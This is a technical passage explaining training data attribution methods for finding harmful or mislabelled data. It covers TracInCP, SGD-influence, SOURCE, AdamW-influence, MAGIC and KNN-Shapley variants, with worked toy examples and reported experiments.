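$$\text{TracInCP}(i) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \eta_j \, \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{t_j}) \cdot \nabla L(z_i, \theta_{t_j})$$

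The derivation assumes that training visits each point once between checkpoints, with a constant step size. TracInCP treats each visit as if it had happened at the next checkpoint, ignoring the order of the data within each interval. Garima and colleagues consider this an improvement in one sense, because another run would shuffle the data differently. TracInCP can also score a point outside the training set by estimating what a visit at each checkpoint would have done.

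### An outlier that helps early

Choosing different checkpoints can reverse a score. The table shows TracInCP scores for the toy case with a step size of 0.1 and two checkpoints, where the predictions are 0 and 3.

| Training value | Contribution at 0 | Contribution at 3 | Validation influence | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
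| 3 | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | 0.9 |
| 10 | +2.0 | −0.7 | +1.3 | 14.9 |

When the prediction is 0, every training point pulls it up towards the validation value of 2, and the 10 pulls hardest. When the prediction reaches 3, it is too high, and the 10 pulls it further away. The early help outweighs the later harm, so the outlier gets the highest score. Removing the lowest-scoring point would delete the 1, which is the most helpful point by leave-one-out.

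Using only the final checkpoint, where the prediction is 4, gives scores of +0.6, +0.4, +0.2 and −1.2. Influence functions give the same ranking, because with one parameter the inverse Hessian only rescales the scores. But the final checkpoint is often a poor choice for neural networks, because gradients become small once a model has fitted its training data.

With self-influence, every checkpoint adds the squared length of the point's own gradient, so the contributions can't cancel. The 10 scores 14.9, while no other point scores above 0.9. Earlier checkpoints matter here because they were saved before the network had fitted the wrong labels. The network that Garima and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels reached 99.6% accuracy on its own training set, so by the end it had memorised nearly all of the errors, and their gradients would be small. Including earlier checkpoints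 may partly explain why TracInCP did well in their tests on mislabelled images, which used self-influence.

Garima and colleagues also checked their approximations on a network with 240,000 parameters trained on MNIST. On 100 test images, the first-order estimate of each step's effect had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss. They used low learning rates and large batches for these experiments to reduce noise, and small, smooth steps also make the approximation more accurate.

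Garima and colleagues then compared TracInCP with the version that uses every step. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed with the full version better than the last checkpoint did. Adding more checkpoints, especially from periods when the loss was falling fast, improved the agreement. On CIFAR-10, an early checkpoint ranked more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while a later one ranked more mislabelled trucks there. They recommend sampling checkpoints more often where the loss falls steadily, and avoiding the unstable start of training and the period after convergence.

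These checks show that TracInCP approximates TracIn well, but they don't compare either method's scores with the effect of removing a training point. In the toy case, the loss falls fastest at the start, which is when the outlier looks most helpful.

### Carrying an early effect to the end

TracIn measures whether an update lowers the validation loss immediately and ignores how later updates change that effect. In the toy case, with a step size of 0.1, each later step moves the prediction a tenth of the way toward the point it uses. If the first step had left the prediction one unit higher, the difference would shrink to 0.9 after the next step and to about 0.005 after 50 steps. TracIn therefore gives the 10 full credit for lowering the loss early in training, even though this has almost no effect on the final model.

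Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, had already proposed a score that includes these later changes. They imagine a second training run with the same starting parameters and batches, except that one point is removed from every batch that contained it. That point's SGD-influence is the difference between the two runs' final parameters.

Running training again for every point would be too expensive, so they estimate the difference from the original run. Leaving a point out of one batch shifts the parameters by η_t/b times the point's gradient. At each later step s, the shifted parameters produce slightly different gradients, which changes the shift by a factor of approximately

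$$Z_s = I - \eta_s H_s$$

where H_s is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. Directions with high curvature lose most of the shift quickly, while flat directions keep it. In the toy case, the curvature is always 1, which gives the factor of 0.9.

A program can compute all the scores in one backward pass. It starts with the validation gradient of the final model, u_T = ∇L_val(θ_T), and works back through the run using u_t = Z_t u_{t+1}. The score of point i is

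$$v_{\text{sgd}}(i) = \sum_{t:\, i \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b} \, u_{t+1} \cdot \nabla L(z_i, \theta_t)$$

This is almost the same as the TracIn formula. TracIn uses the validation gradient at step t, which measures the immediate effect on validation loss, while SGD-influence uses u_{t+1}, which estimates how a change in the parameters after step t affects the final loss. If every update in the toy case uses all four points and training converges, SGD-influence estimates that removing the 10 would shift the prediction by −1.5, the same as the estimate from influence functions.

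Hara and colleagues tested the estimates by carrying out the second training run for each of 200 points. They repeated this with 100 random samples from each of three datasets: census records, newsgroup posts and MNIST digits. They used Kendall's tau, another rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, to measure how well the estimates agreed with the actual results. For logistic regression, SGD-influence scored between 0.93 and 0.95, against 0.70 to 0.85 for influence functions. For a small neural network, it scored 0.75 on census records, 0.45 on newsgroup posts and 0.45 on MNIST, against 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27 for influence functions.

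The comparison favours SGD-influence, because the test uses the same order of batches that the method assumes. Hara and colleagues also used a damping value of 1.0 for influence functions on the networks, which is large enough to hide many low-curvature directions. Even so, 0.45 is a modest result on a network with two layers of eight units. In their theory, the largest possible error grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps if the loss is not convex.

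### SOURCE and data value embedding

SGD-influence needs the parameters from every step it retraces, while SOURCE needs only a few checkpoints. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, treat the average gradients as well as the curvature as constant within each segment of the run, which gives the effect of many steps a simple formula. Over a segment of K steps with learning rate η, a shift made before the segment shrinks along a direction of curvature σ by a factor of

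$$e^{-\eta K \sigma}$$

while the updates inside the segment multiply a point's average gradient along that direction by

$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}$$

For example, after 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, an earlier shift along a direction with curvature 1 has almost disappeared, and the multiplier is about 1, the same as the inverse Hessian gives. Along a direction with curvature 0.001, 99% of the earlier shift remains, and the multiplier is about 10. The inverse Hessian gives 1,000, the value the multiplier would reach if training continued until that direction converged.

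This multiplier behaves much like an inverse Hessian with damping of 1/(ηK), so a damped influence function is roughly SOURCE with a single segment. The length of the training run is therefore a guide to how much damping to use. To score points from an early segment, SOURCE also applies the shrinking factors of all the later segments. It can therefore handle a model trained on one dataset and then another, which influence functions can't represent.

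Bae, Lin and colleagues compared methods by how well each predicted the results of retraining on random subsets of the data. They measured this with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a rank correlation from the TRAK paper. With checkpoints from one training run, SOURCE beat TracIn, TRAK and influence functions with EK-FAC. When scores were averaged over ten runs, SOURCE came first on every task except CIFAR-10. All the methods did much worse when the test removed only one data point.

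In an experiment resembling data cleaning, the researchers corrupted two datasets, one by relabelling 30% of its points, and trained networks for only three epochs (passes through the data) to avoid overfitting. SOURCE predicted the results of retraining best. TracIn did better than influence functions, although it had done worse than them on models trained close to convergence. The researchers caution that better predictions of retraining may not lead to better detection of mislabelled points.

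Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, keep the step-by-step approach but make it cheaper. They remove a point from one particular step instead of the whole run, so the same example can have a different value each time training uses it. Its data value embedding is the resulting shift carried to the end of training:

$$e_t(i) = \eta_t \, Z_{T-1} \cdots Z_{t+1} \nabla L(z_i, \theta_t)$$

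In this version the batch loss is a sum instead of an average, so there is no division by b. The score is the dot product of the embedding with the final validation gradient. The embedding doesn't depend on the validation set, so engineers can store it and score the same data against new validation examples.

To avoid computing Hessians, Wang, Song and colleagues use the Gauss-Newton approximation, which they build from the gradients of the points in each batch. This turns the long product into a recursion that starts at the last step:

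$$e_t(i) = \eta_t \nabla L(z_i, \theta_t) - \eta_t \sum_{s > t} \sum_{j \in B_s} \bigl( \nabla L(z_j, \theta_s) \cdot \nabla L(z_i, \theta_t) \bigr) \, e_s(j)$$

The first term is the point's own update, and the rest subtracts the embeddings of later points in proportion to how closely their gradients agree with the first point's gradient. An early article about quantum computing keeps most of its influence if no similar articles follow, but loses influence if many do, because the model would have learned the same things from the later ones.

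During the training of Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, influence went through three stages. Examples from a very short period at the start had high influence because they caused large updates while the loss was falling quickly. Examples from the next, much longer period had little influence, and after that influence rose gradually. The early part of a neural network's training can therefore have lasting effects, unlike in the toy case.

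An example's position in the training order can also affect its self-influence, so an error that appears late can look worse than an identical one that appears early. Wang, Song and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and looked for the training passages with the most influence on a passage about a military video game, which was itself in the training set. After one epoch, the highest-scoring passage was about the history of war, because the exact copy of the game passage had appeared in the low-influence period. The copy scored highest after the second and third epochs.

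### The AdamW problem

TracIn, SGD-influence and data value embedding use formulas for SGD, but most large models train with Adam or its variant AdamW. Garima and colleagues expected TracInCP to keep the same form with other optimisers, and Wang, Song and colleagues treated SGD as a workable substitute for Adam. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this substitution reduces accuracy.

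They sort errors into three groups. The first comes from formulas that don't match details of the real training procedure, such as the optimiser or data order. The second comes from approximations, such as treating the effect of removing data as linear. The third comes from numerical errors, such as rounding, and was small in their experiments.

AdamW keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. After small corrections for the start of training, it updates the parameters by

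$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta_t w)\,\theta_t - \eta_t \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon}$$

where w is the weight decay and ε prevents division by zero. With SGD, removing a point from a batch just subtracts its share of the update. With AdamW, removal changes both averages, which then affect many later steps, and the division makes the effect nonlinear. The new method, AdamW-influence, removes the point's gradient from the batch and follows the change through the parameters and both averages. This takes about three times as much computation and working memory per step as the efficient form of SGD-influence.

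Deng and colleagues tested both methods by removing a training point from one step, repeating the rest of the run with AdamW and measuring the change in validation loss. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the estimated and actual effects. The first two settings are a simple fully connected network and a convolutional network trained on MNIST. The other two are GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia text and Llama 3.2-1B trained to follow instructions.

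| Setting | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Fully connected network | 0.0001 | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| Fully connected network | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Convolutional network | 0.0001 | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| Convolutional network | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
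| GPT-2 | 0.00005 | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000002 | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every row, but the learning rate often mattered more. At 0.001, a common setting for small networks, neither method predicted the effect of removing examples well on MNIST. The high MNIST correlations at 0.00001 are less useful because the networks had barely trained. Each run had only about 78 steps, and an AdamW step moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at most, so the parameters moved by less than about 0.001. The GPT-2 results are more encouraging because the model was already trained, and learning rates this low are normal for further training.

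Most of the error that remained after matching the optimiser came from the straight-line approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the removal and the end of training. When few steps remained, AdamW-influence ranked the points within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on MNIST. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the size of each point's error without retraining. Its estimates correlated with the actual error at between 0.83 and 0.89 on MNIST, so it could help a data cleaner decide which scores to distrust.

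This fidelity test did not include TracIn, but the results are relevant to TracIn's method of counting only immediate effects. In a separate experiment, Deng and colleagues chose training data by its estimated effect a fixed number of steps later. Looking further ahead captured more of a point's real effect but also added more error. On MNIST, the best distance was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

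### Exact derivatives through training

Part of the error in these methods comes from shortcuts in computing the derivative, such as approximating the Hessian or assuming the wrong optimiser. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes this part of the error. It gives every training point a weight of 1 and computes the exact derivative of the final loss with respect to each weight, through every step of the real optimiser. Deleting a point changes its weight by −1, so the estimated effect of removal is the derivative multiplied by −1. This is still an approximation, because it assumes that the loss changes linearly as the weight falls from 1 to 0.

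Hara and colleagues' formula already gives this derivative for plain SGD with exact Hessians. It was hard to compute for larger models and other optimisers, and before SOURCE the largest model with exact scores appears to have had about 300,000 parameters. MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which starts from the gradient of the final loss and works backwards through training. At each step, REPLAY reloads the parameters, the optimiser's averages and the batch, records how each point's weight affected that step, and converts the gradient into one for the previous state. It saves only a few states and reruns parts of training to recover the others.

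In practice this takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and engineers have to repeat it for every quantity they want to explain. For data cleaning, that quantity can be the average loss on the validation set, so one calculation would score every training point. Self-influence would take far too much compute, because it requires a separate calculation for each training point.

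Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data and retrained with the same starting parameters and data order. MAGIC's average LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, against 0.25 for the best earlier method they tried. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, where the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the straight-line estimate no longer held. Fixing the random choices makes near-perfect prediction possible, but the scores then describe only one run. Averaging over several runs would give scores for the training procedure in general, but would take several times as much computation.

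MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to changes in the data points' weights, so that doubling a small change roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred steps of ordinary training before the scored part often fixes the problem, but MAGIC then can't score the effects of the data used in those steps.

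Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, found that MAGIC can fail badly on a long training run. They trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic problems, and scored blocks of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). For a model with 86 million parameters, the gradient that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over 30,518 steps, and 44.7% of the scores were not finite. Limiting the gradient's size made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. With 12 retrained models per run, neither result was distinguishable from chance.

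Short stretches of training gave much better results. For a model with 152 million parameters, Lee and colleagues scored four stretches of 100 steps, each starting from a different checkpoint, and the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. On the smaller model, the LDS was between 0.90 and 0.99 with batches of 512 blocks. It fell to −0.08 when they extended the stretch to 400 steps and to 0.08 when they cut the batch size to 64. They kept the amount of data fixed, so smaller batches also meant more steps, and it is unclear whether the batch size or the number of steps caused the failure. A gradient dot product from one checkpoint, the simplest form of TracInCP, had an LDS near zero on the same tests.

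Even accurate scores did not carry over to other runs. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser, the correlation between rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. This is a serious problem for cleaning, because an engineer wants to know which data will harm the next model. But the experiment contained no planted errors, and a wrong label may well have a more consistent effect than small differences between valid blocks.

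Broad patterns did carry over. Blocks of arithmetic solved step by step appeared more than twice as often as expected among both the 5% scored most helpful and the 5% scored most harmful. Yet when Lee and colleagues removed all such blocks from a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. The test problems used the same format as the arithmetic blocks, which probably made the model depend more on those blocks. Deleting the worst-scoring 5% would still have removed a disproportionate number of them, even though they were the data the model needed most.

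## KNN-Shapley: averaging over subsets with a nearest-neighbour model

Influence functions and TracIn use models trained on the full dataset, but an exact Shapley value normally requires a trained model for every subset, and 30 data points have more than a billion subsets. To avoid training that many models, researchers either sample some of the subsets or, as in KNN-Shapley, replace the real model with a nearest-neighbour model, which needs no training.

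### Sampling orders of the data

The Shapley value can also be written in a form that is easier to estimate. Suppose the training points join an empty dataset one at a time in random order, and each gets credit for the change in performance when it joins. A point's average credit over all possible orders is its Shapley value, because it is equally likely to have any number of points ahead of it, and those points are a random subset of that size.

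Ghorbani and Zou estimate this average by sampling orders, a method known as Monte Carlo Data Shapley. For each sampled order, they train a model on the first point, then on the first two, and so on, recording the change in performance each time. For the order 3, 10, 2, 1 in the toy case, the validation loss starts at 2 and moves to 0.5, 10.1, 4.5 and finally 2, so the 3 gets +1.5, the 10 gets −9.6, the 2 gets +5.6 and the 1 gets +2.5. Averaging over all 24 orders gives the Shapley values in the earlier table.

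Their algorithm is called Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley because it stops each pass early. Once performance is within a chosen tolerance of the full dataset's, it counts the remaining points in that order as contributing zero. This avoids the slowest training runs, but it also ignores what a point adds to a nearly complete dataset, which is what matters to someone deleting a few points. In the toy case, the loss is 2 both with no data and with all of it, so the algorithm would stop before the first point and score every point as zero. This is unlikely in practice because real models usually improve a lot with data.

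Sampling still requires training many models. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard bound on how many orders guarantee a given precision. If performance is measured as an accuracy between 0 and 1, the bound gives about 212,000 orders, or 212 million trained models, to get all of 1,000 values within 0.01 of the truth with 95% probability. This is the worst case, and rough rankings need far fewer, but Wu and colleagues could only use the method on about a thousand points with simple models. Ghorbani and Zou's faster version, G-Shapley, takes one gradient step for each added point instead of retraining the model.

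The method is more practical for valuing whole sources of data. Ghorbani and Zou used it on patient records from 22 British health centres, and one centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the full population, but at that centre, patients with and without the disease did not differ significantly in age.

### The nearest-neighbour recursion

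A K-nearest-neighbour (KNN) classifier has no parameters to train. It finds the K training points closest to an input and uses the share of them with a given label as the probability of that label. Retraining it on a subset therefore only requires ignoring the other points. Jia and colleagues showed that its exact Shapley values can be computed without sampling, using one sort and one pass through the training data for each validation point.

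Performance on one validation point is the number of correct votes among the K nearest points in the subset S, divided by K:

$$U(S) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{\min(K, |S|)} \mathbb{1}[y_{(k)} = y_{\text{val}}]$$

Here y₍ₖ₎ is the label of the k-th nearest point in S, and the indicator is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Convert every training and validation input into an embedding, a vector of features that usually comes from a pretrained network.
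2. For one validation point, sort the n training points by distance, so that point 1 is the nearest and point n the farthest.
3. Score the farthest point.
4. Work inwards, calculating each point's score from the score of the next point out.
5. Repeat for every validation point and average the scores.

Write mᵢ for 1 if the label of point i matches the validation label and 0 otherwise. With at least K training points, steps 3 and 4 are

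$$v(n) = \frac{m_n}{n}, \qquad v(i) = v(i+1) + \frac{m_i - m_{i+1}}{K} \cdot \frac{\min(K, i)}{i}$$

When the training points are sorted by distance from a test point, the score changes between consecutive points only if one has the test point's label and the other doesn't. The size of the change is 1/K among the K nearest points and 1/i farther out, where i is the rank of the nearer point in the pair.

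The recursion is exact because neighbours in the sorted list are easy to compare. For any two points i and j, the difference between their Shapley values is

$$v(i) - v(j) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{T \subseteq D \setminus \{i, j\}} \frac{U(T \cup \{i\}) - U(T \cup \{j\})}{\binom{n-2}{|T|}}$$

In other words, pick a size from 0 to n − 2 and a random set T of that size from the other points, then compare adding i to T with adding j. Let j be i + 1, so no other point lies between them in distance. If T contains K points nearer than both, neither gets a vote and the difference is zero. Otherwise either would take the same place among the K nearest, so the difference comes from that one vote and equals (mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁)/K.

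The remaining step is to find the chance that T contains fewer than K of the i − 1 nearer points. When every size of T is equally likely, every count from 0 to i − 1 is equally likely too, so the chance is min(K, i)/i. The farthest point gets a vote only if fewer than K points joined before it. This has a chance of K/n, and the vote is worth 1/K, so the point's value is 1/n if its label matches.

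The last step is valid because the Shapley value of an average performance is the average of the separate Shapley values. Wu and colleagues found one case where averaging makes bad data harder to detect. They planted watermarks, odd images with assigned labels that let an owner recognise a model trained on them. Watermarks and ordinary images both scored low on some validation images, so their averages overlapped. Ranking each point by its highest score on any validation image separated them better, because ordinary images are useful for at least some validation images and watermarks for almost none.

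### Two bad neighbours that hide each other

Suppose K is 1, there are four training points and the validation label is 1. If the neighbours' labels are 0, 1, 1, 0 from nearest to farthest, the farthest point doesn't match, so it scores 0. The third point scores 0 + 1/3 = 1/3, and the second has the same label, so it also scores 1/3. The nearest scores 1/3 − 1 = −2/3. Averaging over random orders gives the same score for the nearest point, because it makes a correct prediction wrong whenever it joins after at least one of the two matching points, which happens in two thirds of all orders.

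If the labels are 0, 0, 1, 1 instead, the two outer points score 1/4, and the two inner ones score 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4. The table compares these values with leave-one-out values.

| Position | Label, first case | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Label, second case | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest) | 0 | −1 | −2/3 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
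| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

In the second case, as with exact duplicates, every leave-one-out value is zero because removing either bad neighbour leaves the other as the nearest point. The Shapley value detects both because some subsets contain only one of them.

Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, showed the same masking in a small two-dimensional dataset with K = 5. Only three points had non-zero leave-one-out values. Duplicating every point made all the leave-one-out values zero, but most of the non-zero Shapley values stayed non-zero.

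Near-copies still dilute each other's Shapley values. With K = 1 and n training points, suppose the m points nearest the test point all have the wrong label and every other point has the right one. Each mislabelled point then scores 1/n − 1/m. In a dataset of 1,000 points, a single mislabelled neighbour scores −0.999, but ten score −0.099 each. A large group of near-identical errors can therefore rank as less suspicious than one isolated mistake, even if the group does more harm in total.

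### Theorems comparing Shapley with leave-one-out

Wu and colleagues, including Jia, proved two theorems that favour the Shapley value. One concerns whether scores put training points in the right order. Scores are order-preserving for two points with different scores if adding the higher-scoring point to a random dataset improves performance more, on average, than adding the other point to the same dataset. For a single validation point, KNN-Shapley values are order-preserving for every such pair, while KNN leave-one-out values are order-preserving only when both points are among the K nearest.

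"Performance" in this theorem means the performance of the KNN classifier, so the result doesn't extend to a neural network trained on the same data. With several validation points, the guarantee covers only pairs that have the same order on every one of them, and there may be few such pairs if the validation set is varied. The condition is also easy to meet, because in the proof a point with a matching label always ranks above one without. A rule that gave 1 to matching labels and 0 to all others would therefore be order-preserving too. The theorem shows a weakness of leave-one-out, which gives zero to almost every point, but it is weak evidence that KNN-Shapley ranks points well.

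The other theorem applies to learning algorithms with differential privacy, which add noise so that no single example can change the result much. Wu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the difference between two points' scores. The bound shrinks as the dataset grows, but more slowly for Shapley values than for leave-one-out values. They prove a similar result for stable algorithms, which change little when one point is removed. For these algorithms, the Shapley bound is about eight times the leave-one-out bound with 1,001 training points.

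They conclude that Shapley values have a better chance of separating good points from bad ones. But a higher upper bound allows larger differences without guaranteeing them, and the differences could also reflect something other than data quality. The theorem also covers the exact Shapley values of the private or stable model, which KNN-Shapley doesn't calculate unless that model is itself a KNN classifier.

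### What KNN-Shapley values

KNN-Shapley measures how much a training point contributes to the performance of a KNN classifier that uses fixed embeddings. The calculation doesn't use the network that engineers plan to train, so they can score the data without gradients or checkpoints, and before choosing a network. The scores are the same for any network trained on the data, but they leave out a point's effect, good or bad, on the features the network learns.

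Wu and colleagues tested how closely KNN-Shapley matches a network's own Shapley values. Their training set had 1,000 MNIST digits, including some adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to fool a classifier. The validation set contained only adversarial examples, so the adversarial training images were the most useful. The researchers estimated the true Shapley values for a network with three hidden layers, using a slow method with guaranteed error limits. The rank correlation between these estimates and KNN-Shapley was 0.08. It rose to 0.22 when they divided the points into 100 groups by estimated true value and compared group averages. G-Shapley's correlations were lower, at 0.024 and −0.002.

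These results show that KNN-Shapley scores are a poor estimate of how much each point contributes to a network's performance. The method may still be good at finding wrong labels, because in effect it tests whether a point's label fits the trusted examples around it. A label that disagrees with the labels of similar images is suspicious whichever model is used, and the experiment contained no such errors.

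### Choosing the embedding, K and the distance

KNN-Shapley's results depend on which examples count as similar. KNN classifiers often do badly on raw data with many dimensions, so most users first compute embeddings with a pretrained network. Wu and colleagues compared embeddings from five pretrained image classifiers on Fashion-MNIST with planted label errors, and the choice made little difference. All five are general-purpose classifiers, so this is only weak evidence about medical scans or other data for which a general embedding may group the wrong examples together.

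They also warn that the embedding network must be trained on a different dataset. The Shapley value depends on how the classifier performs without certain points. If those points helped train the embedding, they still affect every distance after the classifier stops using them. A network that has memorised a wrong label may also place that image among images of the wrong class, where the label looks normal.

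Raising the number of neighbours, K, from 1 to a higher value changes only the scores of the K − 1 nearest points, because from position K onward the steps in the recursion are 1/i for any K. In the first worked case, raising K to 2 changes the nearest point's score from −2/3 to −1/6 and leaves the others unchanged. If only one label is wrong, the mislabelled point, in position i, scores 1/n − 1/K when it is among the K nearest and 1/n − 1/i otherwise. A larger K therefore makes the scores less sensitive to the exact order of the closest points, which is often the least reliable part of an embedding.

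The basic method uses distances only to sort the points, so a neighbour that is almost identical to the validation input counts the same as a distant one at the same rank. Choosing between Euclidean distance and cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, changes the scores only when it changes the order.

Errors in the validation set are more damaging. If a validation point in a two-class problem has the wrong label, each training point's score for it changes from v to 1/n − v, so nearby points with correct labels look harmful.

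Cleanlab, a Python library for finding data errors, has a *data_valuation* module that uses ten neighbours by default and cosine distance for embeddings with more than three features. It rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and scores below 0.5 indicate harmful points. The function accepts only one set of labels and no separate validation set, so it has to check the data against itself. This is convenient for people without trusted labels, but like self-influence it can miss errors that many similar examples share.

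### Small subsets and fixed distances

The original performance measure is flawed for subsets with fewer than K points. With K = 5 and one training point, a KNN classifier would predict that point's label with confidence 1, but the formula gives the label a confidence of only 1/5. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, divide by the number of points that vote instead of K. They also give an empty subset the accuracy of random guessing, 1/C for C classes. They call the result soft-label KNN-Shapley, and its recursion takes no longer to run than the original.

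Subtracting the old recursion from the new one shows how little changes. If H_K is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/K and m̄ is the share of training points whose label matches the validation label, then

$$v_{\text{soft}}(i) = v(i) + \frac{H_K - 1}{n - 1} (m_i - \bar{m}) - \frac{1}{nC}$$

With K = 1, H_K is 1 and the correction lowers every score by the same amount, 1/(nC). With a larger K, it adds a small bonus for matching labels. Averaged over the validation set, that bonus is the same for all training points of the same class, so the order within each class never changes. If the validation set has equal numbers of every class, the whole ranking stays the same. Wang and Jia report better detection of wrong labels on most datasets. Any such gain must come from changes in how points of different classes rank against each other or from where a cut-off falls.

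In *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), every training point within a fixed distance of the validation input votes, instead of the K nearest. The scores depend on only three counts, so the data doesn't need sorting. Points beyond that distance get exactly zero for that validation point, whereas the farthest point in the original method still gets 1/n if its label matches. But a validation point in a sparse region may have no neighbours within the distance, and then it can't be used to score the training data.

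Their main reason for this version was privacy. A point's score depends on the rest of the data, so telling people the scores of their own records can reveal who else's records are in the dataset. Their simple attack on KNN-Shapley, which guesses whether a particular record is present, reached an AUROC of 0.765 on one dataset. In this version, adding noise to three counts protects privacy with much less damage to the scores than adding noise to the original KNN-Shapley values.

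### Giving nearer neighbours more weight

Many KNN classifiers give nearer neighbours more weight, which makes exact Shapley values much harder to compute. In the unweighted version, adding a point to a large subset can change performance by only −1/K, 0 or 1/K, so a program can count the subsets that produce each change. In the weighted version, the probability of a label is the total weight of the neighbours with that label divided by the total weight of all K neighbours. The second total varies from subset to subset, so almost every subset gives a different change. Jia and colleagues could compute exact values only by listing every possible set of neighbours, and 1,000 points with K = 5 give about eight trillion sets of five.

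Wang, Mittal and Jia (2024), in *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, made the problem easier by changing the performance measure to 1 if the predicted label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The prediction depends on which class has more total weight, so the denominator no longer matters. They also rounded the weights to a fixed number of levels, which let them count subsets in time proportional to n². They found that weighting improved detection of bad data.

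Lyu and Peng (2026), in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*, solved the problem without removing the denominator. They noticed that computing the Shapley value requires only sums of performance over many subsets, not a count of the subsets that give each result. Sets of neighbours with the same total weight have the same denominator, so a program can add up their numerators and divide once.

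One of their examples predicts a number instead of a class. Four training points have weights 2, 1, 1 and 2 and target values 6, 3, 8 and 4, the true answer is 5, and K is 2. Four of the six possible pairs have a total weight of 3. Subtracting 5 from each target, multiplying by the point's weight and adding the two results gives these pairs numerators of 0, 5, −4 and 1. Each pair's prediction error is its numerator divided by 3, so the four squared errors add up to 42/9. For squared error, the algorithm only has to store the number of sets with each total weight, the sum of their numerators and the sum of their squared numerators. For classification with probabilities, it needs only the first two.

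All the training points can also share one set of tables, which the program builds with every point included before subtracting one point at a time. After sorting, the time is proportional to WK²n, where W is the number of weight levels, so it grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Lyu and Peng also give an algorithm for squared error that needs no rounding and can get within any chosen distance of the exact values.

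In experiments on regression data, rounding to eight levels changed the ranking slightly. Kendall's tau with the unrounded ranking averaged 0.962 and was 0.890 in the worst case. Sampling matched the exact ranking less closely as the dataset grew. With 10 validation points and the same computing time as the exact algorithm, its tau fell from 0.93 for 150 training points to 0.34 for 100,000. Sampling still found corrupted target values as well as the exact algorithm did, so exact values matter more for dividing payments between data owners than for cleaning data.

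### Counting all subsets equally

The Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight, so very small subsets count for a lot. The Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory, gives every individual subset the same weight instead:

$$v_{\text{banz}}(i) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \bigl( U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S) \bigr)$$

This is the average effect of adding the point when every other point has a 50% chance of being present, so most subsets contain about half the data. In the second worked case, the two bad neighbours each score −3/8 and the two good ones each score 1/8, so the Banzhaf value also exposes near-copies. The values no longer add up to the total gain in performance, but data cleaning requires only their ranking.

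Shapley and Banzhaf weighting treat distant points very differently. With K = 1, a point can change the prediction only if no nearer point is present. For the 20th nearest point, the chance of this is 1 in 20 under Shapley weighting but 1 in 524,288 under Banzhaf weighting. Zhang and colleagues found an exact algorithm for unweighted KNN, scored by whether the predicted label is right. It takes time proportional to nK² once the points are sorted.

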